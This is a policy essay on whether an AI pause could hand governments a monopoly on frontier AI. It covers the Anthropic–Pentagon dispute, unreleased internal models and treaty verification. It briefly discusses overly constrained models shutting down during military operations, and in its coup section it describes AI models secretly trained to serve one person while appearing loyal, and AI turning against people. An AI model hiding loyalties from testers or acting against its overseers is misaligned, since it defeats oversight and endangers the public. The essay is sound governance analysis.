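The government had therefore taken one day to cut off a model with hundreds of millions of users, and had then chosen who would be first to regain access to a more powerful related model. Control over who can use a model is an important part of a state monopoly. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and it did not stop Anthropic from training models or make it hand any over to the government. Customers could also still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. A longer order, or one that covered every company, would have met much stronger opposition.

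During a dispute over military contracts, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military," according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

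The courts have disagreed about this. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

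The government has a reasonable argument here. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but thinks the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a government, and they never elected Anthropic. However, voters would seldom find out how an intelligence agency was using a model on a classified network.

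The government could punish Anthropic, but it did not make the company change its terms. It had little need to, because OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the break, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse, and a government with its own frontier laboratory would not need an outside supplier's agreement.

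The dispute also suggests that a state program might have trouble finding staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Some of these employees might refuse to build a secret model for the army. Others would probably accept, especially if a pause had left them without a job.

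The courts would be a weak check on such a program. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained vital AI technology during an active conflict. That case concerned a public order against a company that could afford to sue. If the government trained a model in secret, perhaps nobody would know enough to bring a case.

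### Models that stay inside companies

AI companies currently have exclusive use of the strongest models. In August, Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which it was using heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Anthropic had seen between two of its models earlier in the year.

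By November the gap seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but outsiders cannot test the models to check whether the employees are right. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

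These reports reveal a weakness in pauses that restrict only new training, although they do not show that any government has the internal models or that the companies would have to share them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the owners of existing models could keep using them. If a pause began while a company had a model far better than anything on sale, the public could be stuck with weaker models until the pause ended. A government could then gain a monopoly, as Norland's did in the first section, by buying the stronger model or ordering the company to reserve it for official use.

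Negotiators could close this gap by requiring each party to declare its unreleased models on the first day of the pause and stop using the most capable ones. Companies would object because they use these models to write code, and armies would object if they had already started using them.

### How a monopoly could lead to a coup

A government can have the best AI without becoming a dictatorship. The United States government had an atomic monopoly at home for eight years, and the country held free elections throughout. But an atomic bomb is of little use for governing a country, because it cannot arrest opponents, collect taxes or read people's letters, all of which AI systems might eventually do.

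In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

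Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them, and civil servants have to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems controlled the drones and ran the ministries, plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen:

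- **Open loyalty.** The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce obey them personally, whatever the law required.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody could train a model to serve a particular person while it appeared to serve everyone, and testers might not notice.
- **Exclusive access.** A few senior officials or company leaders could be the only people with the most powerful systems, and use them to gain more power until they were able to stage a coup.

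A state monopoly would by definition give the government exclusive access. It would also make the other two easier, because the government would train the model itself and no outside company could insist on limits. The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" is sensible if a model keeps declining to discuss explosives with bomb disposal teams, but the same training would be dangerous if it produced a model that never refused an illegal order.

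Several of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose depend on having more than one source of advanced AI. They want AI projects to share their best systems with multiple stakeholders, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the pause stopped every developer except the army, governments would have no independent provider of comparable models to buy from.

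The same research gives a reason to support a pause that includes the army. The danger comes from AI that surpasses human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and no one could use such AI for a coup if it were never built. A private monopoly would not be much safer, since Davidson and colleagues also list the leaders of AI projects among the likely plotters. Some existing models may already be close to expert level in hacking, so a pause that began now would not remove the risk entirely.

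### How a pause could prevent a monopoly

Supporters of a pause can answer that most of this argument assumes an exemption for armies. If the rules stop state laboratories as well as companies, nobody trains a better model and the government gains no lead. The drafts by Miotti and Wasil and by Scher and colleagues both take this approach.

The invented probabilities below show how much an exemption could matter. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true.

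| Premise | Pause that exempts armies | Pause that covers armies |
|---|---|---|
| Private developers stop | 90% | 90% |
| A state program continues | 95% | 30% |
| It gets enough chips, staff and models | 80% | 40% |
| Nobody outside the government can check it | 70% | 50% |
| **All four** | **48%** | **5%** |

Even if every figure after the first in the right-hand column were 20 percentage points higher, the total would be only 19 percent. The table covers only monopolies that come from continued training, so it leaves out the case where a government takes over an internal model from before the pause.

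Belrose's best answer would be that advocates are describing an ideal pause, while governments would adopt a worse one. Belrose explicitly distinguishes the two, and most existing AI laws exclude the military, which is good reason to expect the worse one. If advocates accepted a military exemption to get a treaty signed, the critics would be largely right about that treaty, though much less right about one that limited both armies and companies.

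The critics also have to consider whether governments would gain a monopoly without a pause. The American atomic monopoly came out of an arms race that no research pause had preceded. Truman's government needed no moratorium to justify its control, because it considered the bomb too important to leave to private owners. If AI keeps improving, a president may reach the same conclusion about AI companies, and the events of June 2026 suggest that the first steps would be quick. A government that nationalized the companies during a race would also get laboratories running at full speed rather than idle ones.

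Based on the figures in the table, someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a state monopoly without a pause should reject a pause that exempts armies and prefer one that covers them, while someone who puts the chance at 2 percent should worry about both kinds of pause. The monopoly argument therefore depends heavily on how likely a monopoly is without a pause, which its supporters seldom estimate.

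One of Plan A's authors makes a similar comparison in reply to the July critique. The author accepts that the two governments could start with Plan A and then drop its privacy rules, but says the same is true of the alternatives, and that Plan A would at least leave frontier AI with more companies in more countries and let the public see how they trained it. The author also thinks the plan would still work with two changes that would be substantial concessions to the critic, allowing far more private use of AI and dropping the ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to download.

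Another participant in the discussion was not persuaded, arguing that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical plan that keeps the power for whoever carries it out, and that they would always find it rational to choose that one. This is not always true, because courts, elections and allies sometimes penalize governments for abandoning their promises. But the incentive exists with or without a pause. A government that controlled AI companies during a race could drop its promises just as easily.

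The best reply is that almost nobody can check the army even without an agreement. Companies that refuse military work lose it to competitors, judges are reluctant to interfere, and legislators who see classified programs usually cannot discuss them. Rival governments have a strong motive to find a secret military program, and they have satellites and intelligence services to help them. A verified limit would also let their inspectors check military data centers, which no domestic critic could do. Sudland's inspectors might be the only outsiders who ever learned whether Norland's army was training a forbidden model.

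Verification does not have to give governments the view of private life that the critic of Plan A fears. In Cankaya's design, foreign inspectors would not receive the traffic itself. At a commercial data center, the company could keep the records, and its own government would not see them either. But the equipment would make it easier for a government to demand more access later, so the rules on who keeps the records matter as much as the technology.

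Foreign inspectors, however, would work for their own government, not for the citizens of the country they inspected. Norland and Sudland could agree to exempt each other's armies, or to keep quiet about each other's violations because both had something to hide. Publishing the inspectors' findings would make such a deal harder to keep secret and would let citizens see whether their own army was obeying the pause.

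## Institutions that could bind the enforcing states

Inspectors can tell their government that a rival military is training a forbidden model, but someone must then decide how to respond. Responding is hardest when the rival is the United States or China, because no third country could force either to comply. Four kinds of institution might hold both to an agreement.

| Design | Who inspects | Who votes | Who holds chips and models | Military programs |
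|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency (Scher and colleagues) | Agency staff, plus American and Chinese inspectors | The United States and China, each with a veto | Each state, in declared facilities | Same training limits as companies |
| Mutual verification (Plan A) | Each side audits the other | No formal vote; governments bargain | Mostly companies, in jointly audited data centers | No separate class of military data centers |
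| Joint laboratory | Members' own scientists, plus inspectors who look for work elsewhere | Member states | The laboratory | Banned, if the laboratory is to be the only one |
| Shared corporation (Intelsat) | Nobody, in Intelsat's case | Shareholders, in proportion to their stakes | The corporation | Intelsat's treaty left them alone |

### An agency under two governments

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would track chips and supervise training. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The body would sit under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. These two countries would pay for the regular budget. The director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to it.

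Each state would keep its own chips but would have 120 days to move every large cluster into declared facilities. It would update its register of them at least every 90 days. It would need approval to move chips and supervision to destroy them, since it could otherwise hide chips and report them as scrapped.

The council also approves challenge inspections, and all its active decisions require consensus. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own bases unless negotiators wrote an exception. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state cannot block an inspection alone. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this weakness by letting the two governments run their own verification in parallel, with information from the technical body. The agency would have real authority over other countries, but the United States and China would rely mainly on what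 each could find out about the other.

This design would prevent a monopoly on new frontier models, because nobody could train one, but two governments would jointly decide what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse some of these powers, and suggest narrow authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They think a race would be worse, since it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. A monopoly could still arise when the pause ended, because one of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI development project, which would have a monopoly if it were the only one allowed.

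### Mutual audits under Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by six authors that it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow AI development for most of that time and halt it in the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). There would be no global regulator. The companies would keep training models under a ceiling that Washington and Beijing would raise together, and would publish their training methods so that competitors could catch up. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion. Other countries would join later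 as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers."

The plan also has no voting rule for the two main powers. In a hypothetical 2031 dispute, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve it, but American regulators want a ban. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a practice would be banned everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout," considered it unsafe.

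*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the July critique, objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. It suggests that AI 2040's authors left the procedure out because any tie-breaking rule that suited one side would be unacceptable to the other. One of them replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea, but that open research and improvised bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present.

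Plan A requires chips to go to jointly audited data centers, with no military exemption. An army could still be a customer of AI companies, and Kokotajlo wants customers to have some privacy. But AI research would be public, so a military laboratory that found a better training method would have to publish it. Near the end of the scenario, once researchers are certain that AI systems are trustworthy, governments transfer the final say over their nuclear missiles from presidents and generals to those systems. A leader attempting a coup could then no longer launch the missiles.

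A military program outside the audited sites would count as a covert project. Plan A estimates that if the United States carried out the plan competently, a Chinese covert project begun a year before the deal could probably divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes this 80 percent range, and a reader there puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the worldwide total is used for AI research, so the secret program has roughly half a percent as much compute as the open ones.

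*A Short Summary of AI 2040* predicts that a covert AI project would fail if verification works. One reader calculated that the project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that a full-speed race would finish in one. The authors replied that compute drives progress and the project would have very little. Published methods would help it, so Plan A holds back improvements in algorithms and lets compute grow. The authors expect lie detectors and better monitoring to have ruled out a hidden project of that size by 2040.

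The plan is less useful for judging whether the United States would obey. By design, its American government makes only good choices, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Chinese auditors would have the same rights as American ones, but the scenario mostly assumes there would be no American violations for them to find.

### A joint laboratory

Governments could instead put all frontier research in a single laboratory they owned together. People often call this a "CERN for AI," after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Members could follow its work through their own scientists, but they would still need inspectors to look for national programs outside it.

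CERN's rules would be hard to copy for an international AI laboratory. Its 1953 convention keeps it out of military work, requires it to publish its results and gives each member state one vote. Governments could accept these rules because particle physics has few military uses and the convention doesn't stop members from doing weapons research at home. A laboratory with the world's only legal frontier model could not safely publish everything, and neither the United States nor China would want its vote to count the same as a small state's.

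Urenco is a closer precedent. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, using centrifuges that could also make material for bombs. Within a few years A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. Pakistan still had to build thousands of centrifuges, whereas a spy who copied a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

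A joint laboratory would deliberately move the state monopoly to an international body. Whether that made people safer would depend on how the members voted and on where the computers were, because the host country's army could seize the building. The members would also learn the same secrets. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant considered a case in which American and Chinese officials supervised each other's research but kept it from the public. If the researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and could each use it secretly at home.

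Other countries have their own reasons to want a share in a joint laboratory. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, describes them as choosing between depending on American or Chinese systems, which those two countries could restrict or use for spying, and being weaker without them. A laboratory shared with the United States and China would give these countries some influence, but one they built on their own would be another competitor and would not bind either power.

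### A corporation modeled on Intelsat

In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to run communications satellites. Votes depended on investment, and the American company Comsat, which also managed the system, held 61 percent at first. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's stake depended on its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes. The American share eventually fell to about a quarter.

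Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model for an American-led AI project. The model appeals to a leading country because it can start with a majority and give up control gradually as others pay in. But it is a poor model for binding armies. The 1973 agreement did not apply to separate satellites that members used solely for national security, so the United States could build as many military ones as it liked. The Soviet Union also stayed out until 1991 and ran a rival network, as China might do with AI.

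Shareholders also have to trust the country where the equipment is. In the 1970s, Iran acquired a stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and lent a billion dollars for its plant. After the revolution of 1979, Iran never received the enriched uranium it expected. Foreign shareholders in an AI corporation would have the same worry about data centers in Texas, particularly since the US export-control order of June 2026 cut off even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spreading the data centers among several members would reduce this risk, but it would also put more governments in a position to seize one.

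### The Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's INF missile

None of these institutions would have an army, so the response to a violation by Washington or Beijing would depend largely on the other government. In two cases from the nuclear treaties, one superpower caught the other in a violation, and the results were very different.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along the edges of a country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defense. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the border and pointing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation but stayed in the treaty.

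In 1987, the Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the unfinished radar and then stopped building it. The United States made clear that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the existing treaty, and the government dismantled it. The dispute took six years even though the United States had unusual advantages: the radar was enormous, it was years from working, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the next agreement more than the radar.

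The INF Treaty collapsed after a dispute over compliance. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. According to American intelligence, Russia had fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test could be legal by itself, so combining them hid the missile's purpose. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations, including deploying missile launchers in Romania.

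By 2017, Russia was deploying the 9M729 missile. Talks and sanctions on the companies that made it did not stop the deployment. President Trump also complained that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did not bind China, and the United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Withdrawal was the strongest legal penalty available, but it also left Russia legally free to keep its missile.

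An AI violation could resemble either case. A half-built secret data center is like the Krasnoyarsk radar, since the owner can still stop construction and tear it down. A finished model is more like the missile, but worse, because nobody could confirm that the owner had deleted every copy.

Appealing to the United Nations would not help much. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves or their allies. In November 2017, Russia vetoed an extension for the investigators who had just blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the treaty's own staff identify attackers. An AI agency could also avoid the veto if its members could start an investigation by majority vote, but they would still have no way to punish a great power.

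### Sanctions, force and reversible data centers

The MIRI draft relies on its members to enforce it. MIRI describes "protective actions" under Articles XI and XII that escalate from sanctions, to cyberattacks that interrupt the work, to seizing or disabling the hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy a development program, while trying to limit harm to others. These measures apply to members as well as outsiders, so in principle they cover an American or Chinese military laboratory. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralize its large clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

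MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's program. Neither could retaliate as China or the United States could. A missile strike on a Chinese military data center could start a nuclear war, and the evidence used to justify it might be no better than the 2002 evidence about Iraq's weapons programs.

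Scher and colleagues answer that the threat should rarely have to be carried out. Chips in a few known places are easier to disable, so a government considering breakout would expect to fail. They also regard a single superintelligence as at least as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A government that agrees will accept a considerable risk of a smaller conflict to prevent a superintelligence from being built, but one that thinks the danger is exaggerated will not. If the two governments disagreed about this, the more worried one might attack over work that the other considered harmless.

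Some strategists think rival governments would sabotage any attempt at superintelligence even without a treaty. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* explains the hope that the threat of sabotage would force each country to develop AI on terms the other could tolerate, and notes that this depends on whether the threat is credible. With a treaty, each side would at least know in advance which work would provoke an attack.

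Plan A relies on a different threat. The world's computing capacity would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much compute as the old one. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return everyone roughly to where they started. Each government could destroy the other's new data centers, but would lose its own by doing so. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

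The July critique describes several ways this could go wrong. A government might use the threat in a quarrel that had nothing to do with AI, or carry it out because its own economy depended less on chips. The warning signs would also be unclear, because experts may disagree for months about whether a new training method is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The threat may also become less believable as more of the economy depends on the data centers.

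Tom Davidson, a coup researcher, makes the related objection that the plan builds up "dry tinder", meaning chips that a government could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the rules failed. In response, the Plan A team suggests studying a version that limits chips more and algorithms less. A commenter proposed going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One Plan A author thought this could be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would then matter far more, because nobody else would have many.

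### Oversight, whistleblowers, expiry dates and divided control

All these threats depend on a rival discovering the violation. Legislators, officials and engineers inside the country might learn of it sooner. Their record of supervising other secret programs is mixed, and most of the public evidence comes from the United States.

Congress can cut off a program's funding, as it did in 2003 with Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. But a classified part of the funding law allowed some of the work to continue for foreign intelligence, and several tools moved to an office at the National Security Agency. For the most sensitive defense programs, the law lets the defense secretary skip the normal reports and inform only the senior members of a few committees. A secret training run could therefore be legal under American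 law even if hardly anyone in Congress knew about it.

Oversight committees also depend on what agencies tell them. The CIA began its harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects in 2002, but did not brief the full Senate intelligence committee until the day in September 2006 when President Bush announced the program. In 2014, five years after the program ended, the committee concluded from millions of pages of records that the agency had repeatedly misinformed it. For AI, the committees would do better to have technical staff who could read the logs of military data centers directly.

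Whistleblowers can be faster if the law protects them. An American intelligence employee may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it, and the head of the agency then has 7 days to send it to Congress. In 2019, a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine reached Congress through this procedure, although the acting director of national intelligence first withheld it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Thomas Drake of the National Security Agency took concerns about a surveillance program to official investigators, later spoke to a reporter, and faced charges under the Espionage Act until the case collapsed in 2011. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to people who expose violations.

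An expiry date forces a government to defend a program to keep it. There was one on the law that the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress renewed that law more than once while few members understood how the agency was using it. After Edward Snowden disclosed the collection in 2013, opponents used the next deadline to challenge it. The law lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress replaced it with one that ended the bulk collection. By contrast, the authorization to use force that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, has no expiry date, and presidents were still citing it two decades later for operations in countries it does not mention. A deadline on a military AI exemption would therefore help most if the public knew that the program existed and how much compute it used.

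Governments can also divide control so that no single institution can act alone. After World War II, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of American nuclear bombs, and in 1948 President Truman refused to hand them over to the military. Later presidents transferred them in stages so that the armed forces could use them faster, and by the late 1960s the military had practically all of them. A civilian agency could similarly hold a key that a military data center would need to begin a large training run. The need for speed would again be an argument against divided control, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has already told his staff that delay is the greater danger. Even advocates of a national AI program want some division of control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, argues that such a program would need oversight to keep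 any one person from controlling it.

Plan A is weakest on this subject and describes its own treatment of American domestic governance as especially uncertain. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the plan does not address the possibility that a government takes over the AI companies, although it would have the legal means and strong political reasons to do so. China has no independent courts or opposition legislators to perform these checks, so foreign inspectors would have to do more of this work there than in the United States, where Congress and the press would also scrutinize government agencies.

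### Why the leading country might refuse

American skeptics expect an agreement to restrict the United States more than China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concedes that China's poor record on a 2015 agreement about hacking is "cause for vigilance," but still recommends negotiating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that China knows it is behind in AI models and chips and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it sped up. It also argues against treating AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count.

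The second objection is weaker than the first, because the verification proposals rely on counting chips rather than AI. Advocates have two replies to the first objection. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies depend so much on American advances that slowing the United States would slow them too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the American lead was only about six months, which is not much to give up. Neither reply would satisfy someone who expects AI to improve so fast that a six-month lead would be decisive.

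In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the main obstacle to a deal is its terms. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Good verification would not resolve this, because the two sides would still disagree about who should be ahead.

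A example with invented numbers can illustrate when a deal is possible. Suppose that winning a race to superintelligence is worth 100 to either country, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that avoids one, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 to the United States and 16 to China. Suppose a deal still carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, Kokotajlo's rough figure for Plan A. The two countries then have 85 to divide, or 42.5 each if they split it equally.

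| Risk of catastrophe in a race | American chance of winning otherwise | Least the United States would accept | Most China would let it have | Would an equal split work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 64 | 69 | No |
| 50% | 80% | 40 | 75 | Yes |
| 50% | 95% | 47.5 | 82.5 | No |

In the first row, a deal is possible only if the United States gets at least three quarters of the benefits and trusts that its share will not shrink as China catches up. In the second row, the race is so dangerous that equal terms are better for both countries than racing. Kokotajlo believes that AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions, so it makes sense that he proposes terms close to equal. Friedman's objection applies most strongly to governments that think the risk is much lower.

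The third row bears on the view that the United States should extend its lead before it negotiates. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarizes a report by IFP, argues that a longer lead would give Washington more time to manage the risks and more leverage. Leverage would help it get better terms, but a stronger leader also has less reason to accept equal ones, and China might refuse unequal terms or respond by hiding chips. The report's advice to prepare verification and talk to China in the meantime would be useful whether or not the report is right about the lead.

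The example omits a reason for restraint unrelated to China, which is the fear that a president might use superintelligence to become a dictator. Kokotajlo shares this fear. Americans who feared their own government could want a deal even if their country was certain to win the race. One reader of Plan A said that China's leaders have a reason to avoid a deal, because an agreement that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might also weaken the Communist Party. Another reader replied that losing the race would be worse for those leaders.

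Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The model is closer to the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, in which hundreds of officials worked together constantly while Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets, than to a single signing ceremony. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.
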